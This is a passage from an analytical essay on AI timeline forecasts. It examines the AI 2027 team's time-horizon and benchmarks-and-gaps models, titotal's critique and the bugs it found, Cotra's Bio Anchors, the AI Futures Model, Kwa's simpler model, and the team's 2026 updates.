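- whether the doubling time stays the same, shrinks or grows. Lifland gave these possibilities 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic 50%, 40% and 10%.

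If the doubling time shrinks, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. To turn this into an equation, call the first doubling time T₀ and the reduction α. The time needed for *n* doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving for *n* and starting from a horizon H₀ gives

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

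With α = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. The expression in the first bracket shrinks over time, and because the exponent is negative, H grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero. The bracket reaches zero at t = T₀/α = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, after which the equation gives no meaningful value for H.

The next table counts the months from a 15-minute horizon to each forecaster's threshold, using the median values and a working year of 2,000 hours:

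| Horizon needed | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference adds more than two years to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but less than eight months if doubling times shrink. In the second case, it hardly matters exactly what a superhuman coder requires, because the curve soon passes every threshold.

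Lifland and Jurkovic then added about 4 months for the coder to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about a month because companies have better models internally than they release. They also assumed that AI systems would speed up AI research in the meantime, which shortens every path, including the one with steady doubling. To get a spread of dates, they drew most of the inputs at random, as the rail agency did with its rail share. They did not vary the 15 minutes or, in the original version, the 10%.

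### The benchmarks-and-gaps model

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their other model, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR scores against human experts. It estimates when AI systems will match the best humans on RE-Bench. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between doing well on that test and doing the real job. These are the median estimates for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

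| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger, more complex code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised knowledge | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

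The totals are only a rough guide, because the median of a sum of skewed estimates is higher than the sum of the medians. But the answer depends heavily on who makes the estimates. FutureSearch's forecasters used the same structure and saw the same evidence, and their total is more than twice Jurkovic's.

The published medians for the superhuman coder, with 80% intervals, were:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
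| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Every forecaster's *all-things-considered forecast*, their final view after adjusting a model's output by judgement, was later than the models' medians. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz called the other authors' forecasts excellently done but explained why his team expected superhuman coders several years later.

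### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examines the timelines forecast and its code, which is about 300 lines long. The fullest answer is the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025.

titotal's best-known objection follows from the formula T₀/α, which doesn't contain the starting horizon. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

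Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, so AI systems need about 36 extra doublings. If every doubling takes the same time, Jurkovic's threshold moves from 45 months away to 206, or about 17 years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it moves from 29 months to just under 45. This is why runs that used the faster curve stayed near the original date while the others moved far into the future.

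The AI Futures Project replied that this is the wrong way to change the model. If doubling gets easier as AI systems become more capable, then a much less capable system should have a much longer doubling time. The whole curve should shift to the right, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the curve reaches 15 minutes. By my calculation from the formula, a curve starting at 15 nanoseconds would then have an initial doubling time of about 16 years and take about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

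That defence is reasonable, so the test doesn't show that the curve is absurd. It does show that the faster curve depends little on the measured 15 minutes and heavily on the doubling time and the 10%. If each doubling were 5% faster instead, the curve would become infinite after 90 months, and if each were 15% faster, after 30 months. Lifland told Filan that the original 10% was a crude choice that seemed "roughly reasonable". The May 2025 update treated it as uncertain.

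The authors had two arguments for some curve of this kind. If AI systems eventually beat people at tasks of every length, their time horizon will be infinite, which steady doubling never reaches. Long tasks also seem to need the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 100-year tasks to 200-year tasks should be easier than going from one minute to two. titotal pointed out that the original write-up had not endorsed the first argument. In their reply, the authors endorsed it, admitted their earlier thinking was underdeveloped, and said they should have given the faster curve more weight than 45%.

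These arguments are good reasons to expect the trend to speed up eventually, but they don't show when. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well and put the infinite point in 2045. Lifland thought this problem was unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more people agree on how to extend.

While preparing a later model, Lifland tried to estimate how much faster each doubling is than the last by judging how much harder some doublings are than others. He did this without looking at what his answers implied, which kept a preferred date from influencing the estimate, but his intuitions still disagreed. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% faster, and comparing weeks with years implied 30%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the doublings would reach infinity in 64 months at the first rate and 15 months at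 the second.

### A mistake in the speed-up

titotal also ran the model backwards. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI help made progress in algorithms about 1.1 times as fast in 2025 as it would be without AI, and that a superhuman coder would make it several times as fast (8.5 in Lifland's median). The code filled in the values between. Extended back to 2022, it gave a multiplier of about 0.6, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

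The authors agreed that this was a bug. They had meant to interpolate the extra speed, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the two versions give

- intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87
- as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Fixing this bug moved the time-horizon model's median back by about nine months. The corrected fast curve also matches METR's past measurements much better, but the authors say this was largely luck, because they hadn't compared the model with those measurements before publishing it. They say they would have found the bug if they had.

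### The benchmark fit that never entered the code

The write-up of the benchmarks-and-gaps model shows an S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which predicts that AI systems will match the best humans in 2026. titotal looked for this curve in the code and didn't find it. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates instead. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

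The fit also depended on an assumed ceiling of about 2.0, because scores were still around 0.6 and the data couldn't show where the curve would level off. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, it came out close to the current score, and the curve never reached the target of 1.5. The authors defended their ceiling, which they based partly on METR's estimates of the best achievable scores. They are probably right, since a forecast that levels off below what human experts have already scored is implausible.

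The authors replied to the criticism about the missing link between the curve and the code by saying that their ranges were judgements informed by the curve. They added that the write-up printed these ranges, and that the two forecasters' ranges couldn't have differed if both had simply used the fit. titotal had at first accused them of leaving the ranges out of the write-up, but withdrew this and apologised. The authors agreed that the text wasn't fully clear and edited it.

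Lifland and Jurkovic justified the adjustment by saying that the curve probably made progress look slightly too fast, because early 2025 had passed without a new record. That would explain why Lifland chose later dates than the curve's, but not why most of Jurkovic's range was earlier. A reader could easily think the forecast was based on the fitted curve, when the curve had at most a slight influence on it.

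### The graph that the model did not produce

An expandable box in the scenario explained why the authors forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027 and included a graph of METR's measurements with a curve rising steeply through them. Kokotajlo and Alexander later posted versions of the graph with newer AI systems added. Alexander wrote that the new results seemed to support one of the team's predictions. Kokotajlo wrote that they were consistent with the prediction but that it was "way too early to call".

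titotal established that no version of the model had produced this curve. Its caption described doublings that get 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The original graph left out the two earliest AI systems and put the last one at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast.

The authors later found another bug, which made the curve rise faster in 2025 than intended. They apologised and explained that Lifland had planned to replace the curve with a real run of the model but had run out of time. They also argued that the mistake had made their case look weaker than it was, because the curve was above the model's central path for 2025, so systems that landed on the curve were ahead of the model.

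That argument is right about the direction of the error. But agreement with a sketch isn't a successful prediction by the model, and most people who saw the posts couldn't have known they were looking at a sketch. The authors thought most of them would have correctly taken it for the path of the story. However, the box's title described its contents as the reasons for the forecast.

### Six curves through the same points

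titotal finished by drawing six curves, each with a plausible argument for giving some of METR's measurements more weight than others:

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling 20% faster | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's fast curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the recent fast rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
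| A gently accelerating curve fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's steady long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of these and didn't think them equally likely. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog. They drew a different lesson from it, though. titotal recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty and declined to offer a rival forecast. The authors replied that such plans must also work if AGI comes soon, and that a person choosing whether to go to law school makes an implicit bet on the date even if they refuse to name one. For them, judgement plus a flawed model is better than judgement alone.

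The authors are right that nobody can avoid the bet, but whether a flawed model improves it depends on how the modeller chose among the curves. METR had eleven measurements, while the rail agency had two census counts. Eleven measurements are enough to rule out many curves but not to choose among these six.

### Which way the mistakes pointed

A reader named Peter Johnson also found problems in the model, and the team paid him and titotal $500 each. After all the corrections and a few smaller changes by the authors, Lifland's median in the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

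The errors in the published version on balance made the forecast date too early, and the uncorrected median fell in 2027, the year in the story's title. titotal found a similar error in the argument for the fast curve. The write-up cited the shrinking delay between finishing an AI model and releasing it as a reason to expect acceleration, but a shrinking delay makes progress measured by release dates look faster than it was. The authors removed the argument.

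One would expect this if the team checked less carefully when the answer looked right, like the job applicants who missed coding errors that produced an expected result. The evidence is thin, though. One bug accounts for nine of the 27 months, and a single bug could shift the forecast in either direction by chance. The critics thought the forecast was too early, so they may have looked harder for errors that made it so. The team has also reconsidered the fast curve and now gives it more weight, which pushes the forecast towards earlier dates.

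Outside review did little to prevent the errors. The scenario went through many rounds of comments, and the team sent the timelines write-up to the people who received the scenario's later drafts. But almost none of them seem to have looked at the write-up, and nobody raised titotal's objections. FutureSearch's forecasters did review it, but the team had mainly asked them for estimates rather than criticism of the structure.

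### What the model added to the case

The timelines model was a weak check on the year because the team wanted to know only whether 2027 was plausible, and almost any year in the next decade would have looked plausible. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039 in one model and from 2025 to after 2050 in the other. The corrected model's median is more than two years later, but it still gives a 30% chance by the end of 2027, so by Kokotajlo's standard it probably wouldn't have forced a rewrite.

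The model is more useful for working out what the story requires. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold takes ten doublings of the time horizon, so in the 24 months from March 2025 to March 2027 it would have to double every 2.4 months on average. Lifland's threshold would require a doubling every 1.5 months. METR had measured a doubling time of 7 months over the long run and 3.5 months recently. Anyone who believes the story's date therefore has to believe that the threshold is lower, that doublings keep getting faster, or that AI systems speed up research a great deal before they can replace coders.

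Publishing the code had the benefit that Epstein claimed for explicit models. Within about two months, an outsider had found that the 10% assumption mattered more than almost any measurement and that the RE-Bench curve had no effect on the model's output. The scenario's claims about politics and war had no code to run, and the authors were disappointed by how few detailed alternatives and criticisms they attracted.

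The modelling also changed its authors' private forecasts. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier, from the mid-2030s a year before publication to around 2031 as he worked on the timelines forecast. Kokotajlo's moved later, to 2028. The model was therefore partly generative for their own beliefs, although the version that changed their forecasts contained the errors that titotal and Johnson later found.

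If the scenario turns out to be accurate, the judgement that produced it in 2024 will deserve more of the credit than the timelines model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

### What readers thought it added

Many readers thought the supplements played a larger role. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had reviewed the website before its release, wrote in *AI 2027*, a post about the launch, that the scenario's research and supporting evidence "blow everything out of the water". One participant in the online debate said that most of the people outside AI research they had discussed the scenario with were very surprised to learn that the models hadn't generated the story. titotal suspected that the scenario spread because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous, and wrote the critique after seeing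 a video about the scenario get millions of views.

Nobody has measured how much the supplements contributed to that success. In Barron and Fries's experiment, adding a model to a claim did not, on average, change how persuasive it was. Most of the million or so people who visited the website in its first weeks probably never opened the timelines forecast. The supplements may have mattered more to journalists and experts deciding whether to take the story seriously. Lifland acknowledged that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the amount of supporting research as a reason to do so.

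AI 2027 did not claim that its models generated the story. Its front page described the scenario as a best guess "informed by" trend extrapolations, war games and other sources, and called predicting superhuman AI "an impossible task". AI 2027 also printed three forecasters' results side by side, which should have warned readers that the inputs were matters of judgement. Its website offered at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario, which was in effect a public invitation to run the counterfactual test.

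But the timelines forecast carried no prominent warning that it relied on intuition. Lifland had assumed that readers would find this obvious, though he had been frustrated when other forecasters left out such warnings. When critics raised the omission, he hesitated to add a warning because he worried that some readers would then dismiss a model he considered informative. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. In December 2025, the team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". A month earlier, they had added a note to the scenario that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

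Those two notes would have answered most of the complaints about presentation if they had been included in April. Readers still wouldn't have learned that the team chose the year before it built the published model, or that it didn't change the year when the lead author's median moved. Kokotajlo explained both openly, but only after the scenario had reached its readers.

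## Bio Anchors and the AI Futures Model: did the models change their authors' minds?

The AI 2027 team chose a year and then built a model to go with it. Two other well-known AI forecasts started from a model. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the first, usually called Bio Anchors, in 2020. In December 2025, the AI 2027 team replaced its own model with the second, the AI Futures Model. Starting from a model doesn't guarantee a generative use, as Hodges's account of combat modelling showed.

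### How Bio Anchors worked

Cotra wanted to know when AI would become *transformative*, meaning that it changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative system, and how soon a developer could afford them. For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

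Cotra based the first estimate on comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the name. For some, she assumed that AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, with versions for systems that have to plan over seconds, weeks or years. For another, she used the total computation done by the brains of all the animals in evolutionary history. She then weighted the anchors and combined them.

For the second, she used *effective compute*, the amount of computation a developer can afford multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use it. Both factors had been growing steadily. She extended that growth until it met the requirement, which gave a median date near 2050.

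For decades, forecasters had compared computers with brains to predict when AI would reach human level. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted 2010. In 1999 he changed this to 2040, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028 since 2001. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists these forecasts as evidence that the method has a surprisingly good record. The method also leaves forecasters a lot of freedom, since it has produced dates from 2010 to about 2050.

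### One wrong parameter

By 2026 a date in the 2050s looked much too late to most people who follow AI forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander looked for the mistake using John Crox's 2025 comparison, which drew on measurements from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra's estimates of how fast companies' spending would grow and computation would get cheaper were close. But she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and their efficiency had instead tripled annually. Effective compute therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

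Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and a transformative system at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². If growth is constant, the wait is

years = 12 / log₁₀(growth per year)

| Assumption corrected | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Computing power only | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| Algorithms only | 8.3 | 13.0 |
| Both | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Cotra's model assumed that growth would eventually slow, so it forecast 2050 rather than 2042. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

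Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from one study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation it took to match a 2012 image-recognition system. The amount halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, at 30% a year or a halving roughly every 32 months, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. At the frontier, the computation needed actually halved in under eight months. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 system is an easy task.

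Ajeya Cotra had warned readers of Bio Anchors that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist quoted the warning at the time, in a critique mostly about Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing. It was a side point there, but it turned out to matter more than the main one. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model used single numbers for its most important quantities, which made its range of dates too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely.

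The strange biological comparisons had much less effect on the forecast. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and a reader who keeps only the most plausible one gets almost the same date. Critics spent a lot of effort on these comparisons, but the forecast depended more on a parameter that Cotra had barely researched.

### Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the approach in 2021. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected some new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them in time for AI to arrive before 2050 anyway.

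Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that much of this criticism concerned assumptions Cotra hadn't made. He thought the report was more useful for setting a rough upper limit than for picking a date, because if brute computing power would probably be enough by some year, a cleverer method would probably get there earlier.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's conclusion has held up better than his mechanism. No new method has replaced the old one, and AI has improved mostly through more computation and better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. Karnofsky's reading of 2050 as an upper limit is also still defensible, since it is consistent with any earlier date. But that reading makes the forecast much less informative, and Cotra published a probability for each year, which a reader could reasonably take as a forecast.

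### Had social pressure fixed the answer?

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten offered a different explanation for the late date. Perhaps the conclusion was "more or less already written by social pressures and vibes", and if Cotra had found the right figure for algorithms, some other parameter would have moved to keep the date respectable. The commenter meant ordinary motivated reasoning, not deceit. Yudkowsky had insinuated something similar in 2021 by recalling the old joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, as Cotra's median did.

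The commenter's main evidence was that Cotra and Joe Carlsmith later revised their estimates in the same direction as opinion in the field. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and attributed most of the change to thinking and conversation "rather than updates from events in the world". Carlsmith revised his estimate after writing a report that put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 5%. The commenter admitted that both revisions came before the release of ChatGPT, which was when opinion shifted most.

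Alexander answered that Cotra had little room to choose. Hernandez and Brown's study was practically the only one available, and rounding its result the other way would still have given far too late a date. The arithmetic supports him, since the unadjusted 16-month halving time shortens the 21.6-year wait only to 18 years. The commenter replied that Cotra's 2022 revision changed about five things in the model, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra evidently had other ways to shorten the forecast.

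Both are partly right. Cotra had few options for the parameter that mattered most and many for the others. But if she had used the true rate of algorithmic progress, keeping a wait of 21.6 years would have required a gap of about twenty orders of magnitude instead of twelve. She would have had to raise the amount of computation required by a factor of a hundred million, which would have been hard to do without noticing. Several smaller changes, such as slower growth in spending, could have made up part of the difference, but that is a lot of adjustment to attribute to unconscious pressure.

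Cotra's later record doesn't fit the pressure theory very well either. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described a forecast she made that January, after joining METR, when the best AI system had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a bit less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24. By early March a new system had already reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast much too conservative. She erred on the late side even though opinion around her had moved towards early dates, perhaps because she trusts long-run trends. This is only one forecast, and METR's measurement of the new system was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours).

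Dated records could decide between the two readings, especially records of Cotra's own median before she started, the output of the first complete run, and when she set the anchors' weights. If the first run had given 2035 and she had then changed the weights, the commenter would have a strong case. If it had given 2050 when she expected 2080, the model would have changed her mind. Nobody in the exchange cited such a record, and the commenter conceded that the theory was worryingly difficult to falsify.

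### The AI Futures Model

The AI 2027 team left a much better record of whether its models changed its views. Its new model predicts when AI companies will have an *automated coder*, an AI system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. As in the old model, the forecaster picks the METR time horizon this would require, but the new model also estimates the effective compute needed to reach that horizon. It then simulates how fast effective compute grows, allowing for limits on chips and staff and for AI systems that speed up research. Once the automated coder exists, the model tracks *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The team says that data support only some of the inputs and the rest are intuitive guesses.

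With Lifland's median inputs, the old time-horizon model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if doublings get faster, and the new one gives December 2031. The team broke down the five-year difference:

| Change | Effect on the date |
| --- | --- |
| Less speed-up from AI before full coding automation | about 2 years later |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year later |
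| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Counting the computation that experiments need | about 1 year later |

The team concluded that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. The breakdown supports this, since only about 0.6 years of the five-year change came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. But some of the better modelling consisted of fixing mistakes, including the interpolation bug that titotal found and the team's unrecognised assumption that improvements to algorithms don't get harder to find.

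The direction of the change is a reason to believe that the model could change its authors' minds. They were famous for a scenario set in 2027, and they published a result that made it look too early. They would have had no reason to do that if they had wanted only to defend the scenario.

### Whose minds changed, and by how much

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI since 2018, with the reasons they remember. These are the changes since they began modelling together:

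| When | Whose median | Change | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dec 2024 | Lifland | 2035 to 2032 | Early versions of the timelines model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
| Feb 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | Mainly the benchmarks-and-gaps argument |
| Apr 2025 | Lifland | 2032 to 2031 | Results of the two published models |
| Jul 2025 | Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
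| Aug 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 to end of 2029 | A conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| Nov 2025 | Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |
| Nov 2025 | Kokotajlo | to "around 2030" | Events moving more slowly than in AI 2027 |

Models changed Lifland's mind four times, twice towards earlier dates and twice towards later ones, so for him they were clearly generative. The evidence that they changed Kokotajlo's mind is weaker. He credited a model for one of his three changes, but added that he probably found its argument convincing because a recent slowdown in AI progress had already shaped his intuitions. Most of his move from 2028 to 2030 came before the AI Futures Model was finished. By January 2026 his median was December 2030.

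Kokotajlo wrote that he mostly followed the new model where it clashed with his intuition. Intuitively, he expected events to unfold much as in AI 2027 but take a year or two longer, which puts full coding automation in 2028 or early 2029. His median at the time was late 2029, so the model had made his estimate about a year later.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both changed their minds far more before they had a model of their own. Kokotajlo's median went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020, and Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 in mid-2024. Lifland gave several reasons, including that AI systems had done better on tests than he had predicted. He attributed the last step partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner, the kind of influence the commenter suspected in Cotra's case. His starting estimate of 2060 was also borrowed, and matched Karnofsky's, which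 drew on Bio Anchors.

Some of these medians are reconstructions. For example, the 2070 figure comes from a 30% chance by 2040 that Kokotajlo entered on a forecasting site. Several newspapers also overstated the change since AI 2027 by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found the AI Futures Model very complex and built a simpler version in about 15 hours. His version, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), has 8 parameters, while the original has 33. He objected most to the parameter that sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The 10% assumption in AI 2027's model played the same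 role.

Kwa dropped time horizons entirely. In his model, the fraction *f* of AI research that AI systems can do depends on effective compute through an S-shaped curve σ:

f = σ(v × (log CS − log E))

*C* is computing power, *S* is the efficiency of algorithms, and *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter *v* sets how quickly automation increases with effective compute. People do the remaining tasks, and AI does its share almost instantly, so when AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks, the work as a whole goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is twice as fast when AI does half the tasks and 100 times as fast when it does 99%.

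Kwa assumed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. He also assumed that efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. If that rate held, *f* would take about 3 years to rise from 37.5% to 99% at the fast end of his range for *v*, 5.7 years in the middle and 8.4 at the slow end. His full simulation also includes faster research from automation, ideas that get harder to find, and slower growth in computing power from 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

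The simpler model shows that a forecast in the early 2030s doesn't depend on most of the 33 parameters, or on doublings that get faster. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But his model isn't independent evidence, because he started from the AI Futures Model and took his values from other forecasters' models and from asking around. He also thought testing the model against earlier years probably wasn't feasible, because AI did little research before 2025.

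### Grading the scenario

The team also checked its concrete predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
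| OpenAI's annual revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58–66%, while counting each separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the old model that matches the scenario, but 0.66 times as fast as the mistaken curve the team published in 2025.

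A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts raised a more serious problem. The 65% mostly reflected things like test scores and data-centre construction. The team's estimate of *uplift*, or how much AI speeds up the companies' own research, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. The intelligence explosion in the story depends on uplift, so averaging it with many other items obscured the most important number.

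### From April to August 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizons had grown faster than they expected, and they shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

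Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that an automated coder needs from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his doubling time. The change may well be right, but it doesn't follow from any measurement. A forecaster who starts to feel that the date is near can lower the threshold, and the model will then give an earlier date that seems to support the feeling.

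The team was unhappy with time horizons for the same reason, since nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two methods, one that extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company and one that extrapolates coding uplift. The simple version of the uplift method has only three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies 2 times as fast, that the excess over 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

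| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4×, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04×, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound | 44 | spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs 32× | 25 | September 2028 |

Uplift today is therefore the most important input, and the evidence on it is poor. METR's experiment estimated uplift at 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much their own product, Claude, helps them.

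### How independent were the three methods?

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident. He said he had guessed only the inputs and let the model do the calculation. A footnote to the update says that the team may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" but that they did their best not to look at results while choosing inputs. The exception was Lifland, who saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift inputs.

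Not looking at the output is a weaker safeguard here than in physicists' blind analyses, because the simple uplift model's output is as easy to anticipate as the rail agency's. Kokotajlo had also been thinking for years about when an automated coder would arrive. He could pick a horizon, a revenue and an uplift that each felt right for such a coder, and all three could reflect the same belief about its arrival date.

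The methods also feed into the same model and use the same projections of computing power and staff, which the team hadn't updated since December. The three trends are related too, because better coding agents raise time horizons, uplift and revenue. If each method is typically off by two years, averaging three independent methods would reduce the error to about 1.2 years. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the average would still be off by about 1.9 years.

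As a fourth source of agreement, Kokotajlo mentioned that if the events in AI 2027 unfolded at 75% speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% speed, in early 2028. This method measures how quickly events are moving through the scenario. It assumes that the scenario's account of what leads to full coding automation is right, and Kokotajlo had supplied much of that account.

A better test of the methods is whether they bring the forecasts of people who disagree closer together. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and have seen the same evidence, but in April their median dates for the automated coder were two years apart. A reader of the August update pointed out that their forecasts hadn't drawn closer, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. If one forecaster's three methods agree but the other forecaster gets a different date, the agreement probably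 reflects the forecaster more than the methods.

### The result that the model did not expect

On 5 November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the team the measurement it had lacked. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on the measure where reality had been furthest behind.

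Even the most aggressive of the team's August forecasts, from Kokotajlo's version of the model, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If a rival model had given it 40%, METR's finding would favour the rival by more than ten to one. The team listed possible reasons for the miss but reached no strong conclusion.

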